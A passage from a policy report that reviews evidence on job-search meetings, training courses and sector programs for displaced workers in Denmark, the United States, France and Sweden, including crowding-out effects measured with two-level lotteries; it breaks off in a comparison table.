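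According to *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly* (Graversen and van Ours, 2006), the first group received a letter in the second week explaining the new rules. After five or six weeks they had to attend a two-week job search course, and then meet a caseworker every week in one county and every two weeks in the other. Anyone still unemployed after four months had to join a program lasting at least three months. The comparison group had to attend a meeting only once every three months, and most did not have to join a program for a year.

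Half of the people under the strict regime had left unemployment after 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks in the other group. After six months, 21% of the strict-regime group were still unemployed, compared with 28% of the other group. Using the same trial, Rosholm found that average time out of work fell by 2.2 weeks, or about 15%. But Graversen and van Ours counted anyone who stopped receiving benefits for four weeks as having found a job, so some of the gain may come from people who gave up their claims.

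Much of the effect seems to have been a threat effect, since people under the strict regime left unemployment faster even before they entered any program. While they were in training, the rate at which they found work fell by 43%, a clear lock-in effect. Graversen and van Ours saw no reliable gain afterwards, but they could follow people for at most 43 weeks, which is a short time to judge training.

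The job search course looked more useful, since people found work about 35% faster after finishing it. But members of the comparison group who took shorter courses of this kind had no measurable gain, and the job centers did not introduce people in the strict group to employers any more often. Graversen and van Ours tentatively concluded that pressure on the unemployed had a larger effect than the help they received.

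Rosholm estimated each person's risk of having to attend a meeting or program in a given week. This risk explained all of the difference in how fast the two groups found work in one county, and most of it in the other. None of the activities seemed to help once people had attended them. These findings are weaker evidence than the overall result because the lottery assigned people to the whole regime, not to particular activities in particular weeks.

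Distance from the course offers a clearer test of whether it helps people or whether they mainly want to avoid it. Graversen and van Ours (2009), in *How a Mandatory Activation Program Reduces Unemployment Durations*, found that the program's effect was larger for people who lived farther away. This is what we would expect if people mainly wanted to avoid the journey and the course, since a helpful course should help those who live next door at least as much as those who live an hour away.

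People who hurry back to work to avoid a course may settle for a worse job. Graversen and van Ours found no change in the quality of the new jobs, but the Rockwool Foundation's *The Wage Effect of a Social Experiment* reports that the strict regime lowered wages. Carol would gain only about $490 before tax by going back to work 2.2 weeks sooner, because Danish benefits would have replaced most of her pay. If her new job paid 2% less than the one she would otherwise have found, she would lose that gain in about six months. The government would still have saved 2.2 weeks of benefits.

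### Meetings or an early program

The 2005–06 trial tested all its measures together. In 2008 the Danish authorities tested the main ones separately, each in a different region, again assigning people by birthday. Maibom, Rosholm and Svarer (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Early Meetings and Activation*, followed the participants for four and a half years.

| | Group meetings | Individual meetings | Early program |
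|---|---|---|---|
| What people had to do | Weekly for 13 weeks | Every two weeks for 13 weeks | At least 25 hours a week, from week 14 to week 26 |
| People in the trial | 1,360 | 1,637 | 1,723 |
| Extra weeks of work over 4½ years | About 5 | About 7 | About 3 |
| Gain to the government per person | €2,539 | €4,457 | €1,392 |
| 95% range for that gain | −€1,812 to €6,368 | €486 to €8,215 | −€2,485 to €4,856 |

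Only the individual meetings produced a statistically significant gain, and by the end of the period their effect on employment was just short of significant. People in the individual-meeting group attended about five more meetings than the comparison group. Each meeting lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the extra meetings took about two and a half hours at most. The group worked about 5% more than the comparison group over four and a half years.

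The threat of a program was probably not the main reason that the 2005–06 regime worked, because the early program did worst on its own. However, the range of its estimated effect is wide enough to include a gain as large as that from individual meetings. Men who attended meetings didn't find jobs faster than other men, but they stayed in their jobs longer. Caseworkers may have helped them find more suitable jobs, which would explain this better than a wish to avoid the next meeting.

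The recession probably weakened the threat effect too. Participants lost their jobs between February and July 2008, and from that summer the rate at which unemployed Danes found work collapsed. Maibom and colleagues found signs of a threat effect only among people who had entered the early program's trial by mid-April, while employers were still hiring. This finding comes from splitting an already small sample, and most differences between such subgroups could be due to chance. But it is plausible, since people can only avoid a compulsory course by taking a job if jobs are available.

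None of these figures allow for crowding out, so they may overstate how much the meetings raised employment as a whole.

### What the caseworker's choice of course does

Later evidence on courses is much more favorable. Many Danish job centers assign people to caseworkers by day of birth. One caseworker might take everyone born from the 1st to the 7th of the month, and another those born from the 8th to the 15th. Some caseworkers send far more people to courses than others do, so Humlum and colleagues could use the same method as Hyman's study of strict and lenient trade investigators. The birthday rule makes the assignment closer to random. The study covers 167,222 periods of unemployment in 51 job centers.

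Job centers sometimes break the rule, perhaps because a particular caseworker would suit someone better. Humlum and colleagues therefore used the caseworker the rule assigned to each person, even if that person met with a different one.

Two years after losing their jobs, people whom a caseworker had sent to a course were working 29 hours a month more than they would have been otherwise, equal to 29% of their previous hours. They were also 21 percentage points more likely to have a job. These effects are very large for courses that lasted 52 days on average, and Humlum and colleagues explain them by how badly such people did without a course. The effect was slightly smaller in the third year.

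Some of the short-term gain was a threat effect, as people took jobs before their courses began. Employment then dipped among people taking courses. After the first six months, most of the gain came from people who had finished a course, which suggests they had learned something useful.

A simple comparison of the same people gives the opposite answer. Those who took courses worked less afterwards than those who didn't, even when Humlum and colleagues compared people with similar ages, education and work histories. Suppose two clerks have identical records, but one has just had a promising interview. She asks her caseworker to delay a course, and two weeks later she has a job. The other has heard nothing from employers, so she takes the course. The records show the untrained clerk working and the trained one out of work, but they leave out the interview that led to the job.

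More elaborate methods did little to remove this bias. One that accounts for people finding jobs before their courses could start removed only 8% of it, and still implied that courses reduced people's work by 13 hours a month. This casts doubt on much of the earlier research on Danish training, which relied on comparisons of this kind. The bias doesn't explain the poor result of the early program in 2008, because that was a proper trial. But that program was compulsory for everyone still unemployed after 13 weeks, during a severe recession, while the caseworker study measures the effect of courses on people whom some caseworkers would have sent to one and others would not.

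The main doubt about the study is that caseworkers who favor training may also be better at their jobs. However, they had about the same experience and caseloads as their colleagues, and held first meetings at the same point. Humlum and colleagues also looked at people who were very unlikely to get training from any caseworker, and found that having a caseworker who favored training made no measurable difference to them. But that group had only about 5,000 people, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

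"Classroom training" is also a broad label that covers vocational courses, such as a forklift certificate or a computer course, along with counseling and classes in writing applications, which this report would count as job search assistance. Job search classes raised employment about as much as the other courses did, but at first they mostly helped people find jobs in their old occupations. The entire gain from vocational courses and counseling came from people who went into a new occupation.

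The courses raised earnings by making people more likely to work, but had no lasting effect on hourly pay. They therefore did not address the lower hourly pay that accounted for most of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses in Washington State. They still raised the average trainee's earnings by about $750 a month two years after job loss, and Humlum and colleagues calculate that the gain in earnings was 2.7 times what the program cost.

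### Office clerks gain most, if the estimate is right

Humlum and colleagues then divided people by how easily employers could move their old occupation abroad. Many in the most exposed quarter had been office clerks, like Carol. The less exposed group included many childcare workers.

Two years after losing their jobs, exposed workers who took a course were working 55 hours a month more than they would have without it, compared with 19 hours more for other workers who took one. Without training, exposed workers did especially badly. One would expect this pattern if their old skills were no longer in demand, because they would then gain more from a new occupation than a childcare worker who could find a job at another nursery. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and Humlum and colleagues advise caution.

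If exposed workers do gain more from the courses, caseworkers could get more out of the same number of courses by giving those workers priority. Humlum and colleagues estimate that sending only exposed workers would raise the gain per trainee from 24 hours a month to 52. This would be simple, because caseworkers already know each person's previous occupation.

The people who were most reluctant to train also seemed to gain the most. A voluntary program would tend to miss them, which is an argument for the Danish practice of making courses compulsory. But people may resist a course because it would take away something that earnings don't measure, such as time with their children, and sending them would still look like a success in a study of earnings.

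### A degree after an injury

Danish job centers mostly offer short courses. In *Changing Tracks* (2025), Humlum, Munch and Plato studied what several years of college can do for Danes who were hurt in accidents at work and can't go back to their old jobs. In physically demanding work, injuries displace people as often as mass layoffs do, according to the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025).

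Only some Danish vocational qualifications give direct entry to a related degree. A trained carpenter can go straight into a degree in construction architecture, but a landscape gardener with otherwise similar training would have to finish high school first. A carpenter and a gardener with the same back injury therefore have different chances of retraining, for reasons that have little to do with their ability. The economists checked that the two groups had similar earnings and school grades before the injury, and that uninjured workers in both groups fared alike.

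Injured workers who took a degree because they had this access later earned 25% more than before the accident. Similar workers without access ended up on disability benefits. The government recovered four times what it spent supporting the workers who took degrees, because they paid taxes for years instead of drawing benefits.

Few injured workers took this route, even though Danish degrees are free and students get generous support. In the 2023 version of the study, 13% had enrolled in a degree within ten years. About half of those in their early twenties enrolled, compared with 6% of those in their forties and nobody over 50. The economists estimate that retraining would have paid for itself for 34% of the group in their forties. Some of them could not get in or lived too far from a college, and others could not afford to give up the income.

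In a later paper, *Reskilling and Resilience* (2025), Humlum and Plato estimate that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers. It improved their partners' mental health by as much, though it led more couples to separate.

These results support Jacobson and colleagues' argument, based on American data, that workers who have lost a career need about two years of college or more. But a laid-off clerk would probably gain less from a degree than an injured carpenter, because the carpenter's alternative was to live on disability benefits until retirement, while the clerk could find another office job at somewhat lower pay. The degrees also moved people out of physical work and into the kind of work that AI is becoming able to do. The design of the degrees might still carry over to workers displaced by AI. They built on what people already knew, so a carpenter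 of 35 did not have to start again among school-leavers.

### Why Danes lose less after a layoff

Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, used the same method to measure earnings losses after layoffs in seven European countries. Losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden, three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, and in between in France and Austria. Most of the gap arose because fewer laid-off workers in southern Europe found another job.

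Programs could explain some of that, since caseworkers and courses both helped Danes into work, but so could stronger demand for workers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* (2022), reported in its summary that countries' use of active labor market programs predicted a significant part of the differences. The published version's summary omits this finding. Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of programs from everything else that Denmark and Sweden have in common.

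*Long term effects of losing a job are less severe in northern Europe*, from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, suggests that Finland might do slightly worse than its neighbors because it spends less on programs and assigns more people to each caseworker. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not include Finland.

Wage structure also affects how much displaced workers lose. In every country studied, a substantial part of the fall in wages came from losing the premium paid by higher-paying employers. If the best-paying firms pay 20% more than ordinary firms in one country and 8% more in another, a worker who moves from a top-paying firm to an ordinary one loses 17% of her pay in the first country and 7% in the second, even if both run identical programs. Unions and employers' associations negotiate much of Danish pay, which tends to keep such gaps small.

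In the caseworker study, courses also got more people into work but did not raise their hourly pay for long. Programs therefore probably explain part of the difference in how many people find new jobs, but much less of the difference in what those jobs pay.

### What another country could copy

Employers in the United States can dismiss people about as easily as Danish employers can, so the country already has the first part of the Danish system, but it lacks the benefits and most of the programs.

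Frequent individual meetings are the easiest part of flexicurity to copy. They need no unions and little money, and Nevada got good results from a single one. An American government would recover less money than Denmark's did because it collects less tax. Danish taxes on income and spending took about 53% of the extra earnings in the 2008 trial, or roughly €3,400 per person. At a rate of 25%, the same earnings would bring in about €1,600. That is still several times what Nevada's meeting cost per person, before counting any benefits saved.

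Danish courses are harder to copy in the United States, because Danes can live on their benefits while they study. The average Danish course starts in week 18 of unemployment. In most American states, someone who started then would have only eight weeks of benefits left and would need savings or a short course. Starting earlier would help, but it would also enroll more people who were about to find work anyway.

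Compulsion also depends on generous benefits. A Dane who misses a meeting could lose up to two years of support, much more than an American could. If a US state copied Denmark's obligations without the generous benefits, people might stop claiming, as some did in Maryland and Kentucky, and the state would save money without finding them jobs.

Benefits as generous as Denmark's require high taxes and broad agreement to pay them. Danish unions have historical ties to the unemployment funds, which gives them a stake in the system and makes it easier to accept weak protection against dismissal. A government elsewhere could run the insurance itself and require everyone to join, but it would find it harder to persuade workers to give up job protection for benefits that a later government might cut. Denmark has itself reduced the maximum duration of benefits, from four years in 2005 to two years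 now.

The system also needs employers who are hiring. After hiring collapsed in 2008, the comparison group for the individual meetings, who got the normal Danish services, had jobs for only about 55% of the next four and a half years. Five extra meetings with a caseworker added only seven weeks of work over that time. For the rest of the slump, benefits protected people more than the programs did, and the government had to pay those benefits just as its tax revenue was falling.

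## Training programs built around one industry's employers

Sector programs train people for jobs in one growing industry, and employers in that industry help design the course. Several years after applying to the best American programs, people who got a place were no more likely to have a job than those who missed out, but they earned roughly 15% to 30% more. Danish courses had almost the opposite effect, getting more people into work without raising their hourly pay for long. Community organizations started the American programs in the late 1980s, mainly for people on low incomes without a degree. Attempts to copy the best ones have often failed, and the main trials included few people who had lost well-paid jobs.

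### From application to first job

Per Scholas, a nonprofit that started in the Bronx, gives free training for jobs in information technology (IT). According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), applicants in the first trial needed a high school diploma or equivalent and at least 10th-grade English and math. Staff screen for people who can finish the course and succeed in IT, but turn away anyone who could easily find a job without the training.

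The Per Scholas course takes 15 weeks, at 30 to 35 hours a week in the first trial. Trainees learn to repair computers and fix network problems, and they prepare for a certificate that employers across the industry recognize. They also practice interviews, sometimes with the employers who advise Per Scholas on what to teach. Staff use their contacts to help graduates find jobs. In the second trial, staff also stayed in touch with graduates, pointed them toward higher-level jobs, and helped those who lost a job find another quickly. The program costs about $8,000 a person, over three times the average WIOA voucher.

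Trainees on a free course still go almost four months with little or no pay. Year Up, a program for people aged 18 to 24, offers six months of classes in IT and finance and a six-month internship. Trainees get a weekly allowance, typically $150 during the classes and $220 during the internship. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) puts the cost at $28,290 a person, of which employers pay $16,700 in return for the interns. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) argues that participants also need help with childcare, transport and mental health to get from training into a job.

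### What the main trials found

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the main randomized trials. Besides Year Up and Per Scholas, these covered Project QUEST, which supports mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio through one to three years of community college, usually for health care jobs such as nursing. The WorkAdvance trial tested the same design at four organizations, including Per Scholas.

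The table shows how much more people earned if they won the lottery for a place, counting from the date of the lottery.

| | People | Year 2 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project QUEST | About 340 | Slightly less | +21% in year 6, +18% in year 9, +15% in year 11 |
| Year Up, eight urban areas | 2,544 | +39% | +41% in year 3, +34% in year 5, +30% in year 7 |
| Per Scholas, first trial | 443 | +32% | Survey ended after year 2 |
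| Per Scholas, second trial (part of WorkAdvance) | 700 | +26% | +14% in year 7, +15% in year 8, +6% in year 9, +5% in year 10 |
| WorkAdvance, all four sites | 2,564 | +14% | +12% in year 3, +12% in year 6 |

Project QUEST's gains came late because most participants were still in college in the second year. Year Up has the strongest evidence of these programs because its trial was large and earnings rose in nearly every city. In year 7, its participants earned $8,251 more than the comparison group, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking.

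In the second Per Scholas trial, the Per Scholas group earned about $42,000 more than the comparison group over ten years, but the gains in the last two years were not statistically significant. In year 9, average earnings rose by $3,500 in the comparison group and by only about $500 in the Per Scholas group. This narrowing could be chance, because earnings vary more between people as they get older, which makes small differences harder to detect. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used tax records to follow people from the first trial and found that their gains lasted a decade.

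### Better jobs more than extra work

In years 2 and 3, people in WorkAdvance earned $1,965 more a year than the comparison group, or 13%. Over those two years, they had earnings in only 0.25 more quarters, or 5%. The comparison group earned an average of about $5,800 per quarter worked. At that rate, the extra quarters explain about 37% of the two-year gain, and the rest must come from higher hourly pay or longer hours. Surveys in all four of the main evaluations point mostly to higher hourly pay.

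WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the target industry, from 21% to 45%. The industries participants entered paid 11% more on average, and the occupations 19% more. But in the comparison group, people who moved to an industry where average pay was $1,000 higher earned only about $270 more themselves. On that basis, better-paying industries explain a little over a third of the second-year gain. The same calculation for occupations gives about two-fifths, though much of that overlaps with the industry estimate.

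These shares are rough, because they are too low if the economists put some jobs in the wrong industry and too high if more able people get into well-paid industries anyway. Katz and colleagues think WorkAdvance also helped people find better jobs within the target industry, perhaps at employers that pay more. That would help displaced workers too, since some of their lost earnings come from moving to employers that pay less.

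Screening probably helps the program work, but it cannot explain the gains by itself, because the people who lost the lottery had passed the same screening. An employer who would ignore an applicant with no IT experience may interview one whom Per Scholas has chosen and trained. Screening also affects how many people finish. Suppose a course adds $6,000 a year to the earnings of everyone who completes it. If 80 of 100 people finish, the average gain per person offered a place is $4,800. If the program relaxes its standards and only 40 finish, the average falls to $2,400, and employers may stop trusting the program's recommendations.

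Job placement without training seems to help workers less than placement with training. The WorkAdvance organizations in Ohio and Tulsa at first tried to place half of their participants in jobs before training them. They found that this worked poorly and largely gave it up. Later participants gained more than earlier ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the copies fell short

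The four WorkAdvance organizations followed the same design and got very different results.

| | Target industries | Rise in share working there | Gain in yearly earnings, years 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | 42 points | $4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, northeast Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 18 points | $1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | 23 points | $870 (6%) |
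| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Environmental cleanup, pest control | 11 points | −$90 (−1%) |

Only the gain at Per Scholas was statistically significant. St. Nick's did much worse in the same city, so the local labor market can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that St. Nick's trained people for an industry that paid about the same as the jobs they could already get. Experience probably mattered too, since Per Scholas had run this kind of program for years, while the organizations in Ohio and Tulsa essentially built theirs for the trial. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* concluded that some sector programs will not raise employment or earnings.

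Three later trials of health care programs, including ones in San Diego and Seattle, found no measurable gain within three years. Their participants got little more training than the comparison group found elsewhere, a problem that also weakened the WIA trial. By contrast, Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54% in its second trial. The health care programs also seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. A manufacturing program in Illinois, however, raised second-year earnings by 28%.

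Year Up's own program was also hard to replicate. The organization designed a cheaper version that used community colleges' teaching and buildings, but a trial of that version found no effect on earnings after three years.

In a review that Anthropic published in 2026, David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff examined 56 randomized American studies. They found that the best sector programs raised earnings several times as much as ordinary training, but that attempts to replicate them had often failed. One of the review's explanations, according to the newsletter Work Shift, is that a program can take years to build relationships with employers and learn which skills a region needs.

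The best evidence that employers matter comes from comparing Year Up's sites. Chetty and colleagues used tax records to predict what each participant would have earned without the program, based on earlier pay, industry, age, neighborhood and other details. When they checked the method against 37 randomized trials, its typical error was about $2,100 a year, roughly the same as the trials' own error. This check matters because similar methods did badly on Danish courses. Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to choose training programs to invest in.

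Year Up teaches much the same material everywhere, but participants' earnings gains vary widely. In one city, the average gain grew from $3,781 a year for people who enrolled in 2007 to $13,247 for those who enrolled in 2022, while in another it stayed at about $6,800. The best predictor of the gain was the share of participants who had full-time jobs in the target industry within four months of finishing. The average gain was $3,040 a year where that share was below 31% and $10,163 where it was 80% or more.

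This pattern fits the idea that weak ties with employers explain many of the failures. But a site may also place more people because local firms are hiring or because it admits stronger applicants. Errors in the method could explain most, but not all, of the pattern. The placement share is still useful to funders as an early warning, because it is available years before anyone can measure earnings.

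### A laid-off accountant

The percentage gains are large partly because participants earned little to begin with. People in the first Per Scholas trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before it. In the second trial, the comparison group earned about $15,800 a year in years 2 and 3, so a gain of $4,877 was a 31% increase.

Dana, a hypothetical accountant, earned $80,000 before she was laid off and could now get a job at $60,000. Mediabistro's *Per Scholas Inc*, a listing for a course in managing Salesforce business software, gives an average salary of $51,000. According to the listing, graduates with less than two years' experience in technology will generally start in entry-level tech support. If Dana took the course and earned the average salary, she would make $9,000 a year less than in the job she can already get. Per Scholas might turn her away for that reason, and Year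 Up would not take her because of her age.

The same dollar gain would be only 8% of Dana's $60,000, and there is little reason to expect Dana to gain that much. Participants gained mainly because the programs got them into better-paid occupations that had been closed to them, but Dana already had a well-paid occupation. The Anthropic review cautions that sector programs were not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes. Jacobson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about long-tenured workers.

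Carol, the claims clerk, is a closer match. The study that included the first Per Scholas trial also tested a Boston program that trained people for medical office jobs in about 20 weeks. All three programs in the study raised second-year earnings by 27% to 35%. Carol would probably gain much less, because a medical office job might pay no more than her old one. She might benefit most from the program's contacts at hospitals.

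A sector program for people like Dana would have to prepare them for jobs that pay $70,000 or more, and would need employers willing to hire career changers at that level. None of the programs in the main trials did this.

### IT courses since AI

Year Up and Per Scholas achieved their results by training people for entry-level IT and office jobs, many of which AI may now affect. Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that entry-level tech hiring in New York has fallen sharply, hurting people from training programs as well as college graduates. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, according to Stanford research reported by Work Shift. The research doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

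The most recent earnings estimates for Year Up, which end in 2024, don't yet show a collapse. People who enrolled in 2022 were earning $9,077 more two years later, compared with $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, and the difference could be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that the gains may survive changes in technology, because 90% of participants had changed jobs within five years and still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted. But most of them changed jobs while employers were still hiring for the work they had trained for. Changing employers will help less if AI shrinks a whole occupation.

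Per Scholas' *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes building AI into its teaching and adding courses for data centers, other critical facilities and advanced manufacturing. In Chicago, Per Scholas designed a data center course with staff from Equinix, a data center operator, and expects to train more than 300 people over two years. In January 2026, it also started a course in building AI tools, but only for graduates who already have experience in technology. The course may help them move up, but it doesn't help beginners who can't get a first job.

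Per Scholas has changed its training before, moving from computer repair to a wider range of IT work between its two trials, and it raised earnings in both. Its new data center courses may be a sensible response to AI, since data centers need technicians on site. But no trial has tested these courses yet, and both earlier trials took place in the Bronx. Researchers are now running a trial at sites outside New York.

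Per Scholas is also trying to expand at a lower cost by working with local partners. BriefGlance's *Per Scholas Unveils Blueprint to Bridge US Tech Talent Gap* (2026), which repeats the organization's own figures, reports that this approach has cut the cost per trainee from $12,000 to $10,000 and could cut it to $7,600. Year Up's cheaper version failed, which is a reason to test the partner approach before expanding it.

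Fortune (2026) reports that 85% of Per Scholas trainees graduate and 80% of graduates find full-time work within a year, so about 68 of every 100 people who start do so. One graduate of a 15-week software course searched for eight months before finding a job as a developer. The 80% figure doesn't show how many graduates work in IT or what they earn, and it has no comparison group. In year 3 of the second trial, 81% of the people offered Per Scholas had jobs, compared with 75% of those not offered it.

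Launchpad Philly, which began teaching high school students and recent graduates to code in 2022, is now rewriting its course around AI skills and project management (Redelmeier, 2026, *A program that taught Philly kids to code*). New York City is spending $10 million to train 40,000 people for AI jobs (Gioino, 2026, *No city employs more tech workers than New York*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are supplying credits and certificates to a nonprofit in Queens, which has trained about 500 people so far. The city's budget comes to $250 a person, about a thirtieth of what Per Scholas spends per person. That might pay for an online course and a certificate, but it would leave almost nothing for screening, coaching or finding employers who will hire the graduates.

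## The French experiment on whether helped job seekers take jobs from others

The trials of Per Scholas, the WIA programs and Nevada's meetings all compared people who got help with people looking for work in the same area. If the first group got jobs that the second group would otherwise have had, these trials overstated the programs' benefits. A French experiment measured this crowding out by using a lottery to decide how many people in each town would get help. On average, most of the apparent gain came from other job seekers doing worse.

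### Why an ordinary trial cannot see it

A trial that only compares employment between people who got help and an equal number who didn't can't show whether the helped group took jobs from the others. A gap of 4 percentage points could mean that the helped group gained 4 points and nobody lost anything, or that it gained 2 points while the others lost 2, leaving total employment unchanged.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a third group of similar people in places where nobody gets the help. They also need to choose those places at random. Otherwise a town with the program might differ from a town without it for another reason, such as a recent factory closure.

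### A lottery for towns, then one for people

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used two lotteries in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* They sorted 235 local labor markets, each served by one public employment office, into groups of five similar areas. The first lottery assigned each area in a group a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The second lottery picked which eligible job seekers in each area would get the offer.

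Nearly 30,000 job seekers took part between 2007 and 2010, according to J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials. They were mostly in their mid-twenties, had at least a two-year degree and had gone without stable work for at least six months. Two-thirds had worked too little to get unemployment benefits. They were therefore people who had never become established in work, unlike displaced workers such as Carol, the claims clerk.

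The help came from private agencies and lasted up to a year. In a presentation of the study, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) said each adviser had about 30 job seekers, compared with 120 in the public service. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, with a third paid when the person enrolled, a third when they signed a contract for at least six months, and a third if they still had a job six months later. People who weren't offered this help could still use the public service.

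### A small gain that soon disappeared

Eight months after the lottery, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without an offer in the same areas, which is the gain an ordinary trial would have measured. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas with no program. Compared with people in those areas, people with an offer were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference that was not statistically significant.

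Only 35% of the people offered help enrolled. If crowding out affected everyone in an area equally, those who enrolled gained about 5 points, while those who declined lost 2.1 points, as did people who got no offer. The average for everyone offered help is the 0.4 points. The agencies helped their own clients, but so few people enrolled that the losses among those who declined canceled most of the gain.

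The employment gap between job seekers who were offered help and those who were not had closed by the twelfth month. The extra jobs were on fixed-term contracts, which the agencies' payments rewarded, and they did not lead to more permanent ones.

Crowding out was worst where eligible job seekers competed for few jobs. In the most competitive markets, job seekers who weren't offered assistance were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than those in areas with no program. Crépon and colleagues also found more crowding out in weak labor markets and where graduates competed mainly with other educated workers. They concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

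The average loss of 2.1 points is less certain than it sounds. In an early draft, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2011) found no crowding out. The 2012 presentation, which covered people who were out of work at the start, found crowding out among men but not women, and estimated that the program had created two jobs for each one lost. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) describes the French effect on people without help as small and statistically insignificant. The French evidence of crowding out is strongest for the places where jobs were scarcest.

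### Adding up the gains and losses

If a share *p* of job seekers gets help, the change in total employment is:

change in total employment = *p* × (effect on the helped) + (1 − *p*) × (effect on the unhelped)

Both effects are measured against places with no program. Suppose a town has 8,000 job seekers and helps 25% of them. Help raises the employment of those 2,000 people by 2 points, which is 40 jobs. The other 6,000 lose 0.5 points, which is 30 jobs. The town has ten more people in work, or 0.125% of its job seekers:

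0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = +0.125 points

An ordinary trial in this town would show a gap of 2.5 points between the two groups, which would suggest that the program created 50 jobs, five times the true number. The small loss has such a large effect because it falls on three times as many people as the gain.

The effect on the helped equals the gap plus the effect on the unhelped, so the formula can also be written as:

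change in total employment = *p* × gap + (effect on the unhelped)

Small losses among other job seekers could cancel a program's gains. In the 2009 Nevada trial, the state called in about 15% of the claimants, and they were 8.2 points more likely to have a job in the second quarter after their claim. If each of the other claimants had become 1.2 points less likely to have one, total employment would not have changed. Nobody measured whether this happened, but it is quite possible because unemployment in Nevada was over 12%.

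With the French averages, and assuming that half of job seekers get an offer, the formula gives −0.85 points. Taken literally, this means the program destroyed jobs. The result would be zero if the program had only changed who got a fixed number of jobs, so either it made hiring work less well or, more likely, the negative figure is partly due to chance.

The formula also can't predict what happens when a program expands, because the two effects change with *p*. At 100%, everyone is helped, so the second term disappears. But helped job seekers then compete only with one another, so they also lose the advantage they had over other applicants.

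### Denmark's strict regime, looked at again

Gautier and colleagues reanalyzed the Danish trial of 2005–06, in which two counties assigned half of newly unemployed people to an early job search course and frequent meetings. Earlier studies had compared the two halves with each other, but Gautier and colleagues compared both with newly unemployed people in other counties, adjusting for differences between the counties a year earlier.

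Within three months, people under the strict regime were 5.9 percentage points more likely to have left unemployment than people in other counties, while those who got the usual services were 3.3 points less likely. Over a third of the 9.2-point gap between the two groups therefore came from the second group falling behind. After a year, however, the second group was slightly ahead of people in other counties, so most of the harm was a delay in finding work.

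This evidence is weaker than it would be if the counties had been chosen by lottery. The two counties had volunteered, and because there were only two, a local downturn that winter could be mistaken for crowding out. Unemployment had previously followed nearly the same path in the two counties and the comparison counties, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Graversen and van Ours, who had studied the same trial, thought crowding out must be small because participants never made up more than 8% of the unemployed. Gautier and colleagues instead estimated participants' share within the two counties. About 5% of unemployed people found work each week, and new participants kept replacing them, so after four months participants would make up about a quarter of the unemployed. Their share rises to nearly 30% after allowing for the long-term unemployed, who compete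 less for the same jobs.

Whether the strict regime is estimated to have raised employment depends on the assumed share of competing job seekers who were under it. If only people in the trial were competing, half of whom were under the strict regime, the formula gives a gain of 1.3 points at three months. If the share was 30%, and everyone else lost as much as the people on the usual services, it gives a loss of about 0.5 points.

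### Sweden's extra meetings

In 2015, Sweden ran a trial with two levels of lottery, like the French one, but for newly unemployed people of all kinds (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019, *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*). Of 72 employment offices, 36 were chosen at random to offer additional meetings to about half of their new job seekers, also chosen at random. Depending on the office, these were three individual meetings in person, three by phone or online, or five group seminars.

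Compared with people at the other 36 offices, those assigned to the meetings were 1.8 points more likely to leave unemployment within three months. Those not assigned, at the same offices, were 1.5 points less likely. The meeting group was 53% of the total, so the formula gives:

0.53 × 1.8 + 0.47 × (−1.5) = +0.25 points

The gain is real but less than a tenth of the roughly 3.4-point gap that an ordinary trial would have shown. It is also an average over everyone assigned, only 23% of whom attended any of the extra meetings.

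The losses must have come from competition for jobs, not from offices taking advisers away from people outside the program. Cheung and colleagues found that those people had as many meetings and job leads as before, and that their advisers were just as experienced and no busier.

Job seekers in Sweden have to report their applications every month, so the economists could also see how the meetings worked. People in the program did not apply for more jobs. Advisers gave them 6.5% more job leads, and they followed up nearly all of the extra leads. The group seminars produced no extra leads and had the weakest results. A good lead gets someone to a suitable vacancy early, which can also keep another applicant from getting the job.

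Cheung and colleagues then split the offices by local unemployment. The last column applies the formula with the same 53% share.

| Local unemployment | Gap an ordinary trial would report | Effect on the helped | Effect on the unhelped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | +2.7 points | +2.6 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Above the median | +4.3 points | +1.3 | −3.0 | −0.7 |

The results of an ordinary trial would have supported holding the meetings where unemployment was high, although they may have done no good overall there. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but the difference in crowding out is too large to dismiss easily.

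### Where the three countries agree

| | France | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Graduates under 30, mostly out of work for six months or more | Newly unemployed people | Newly unemployed people |
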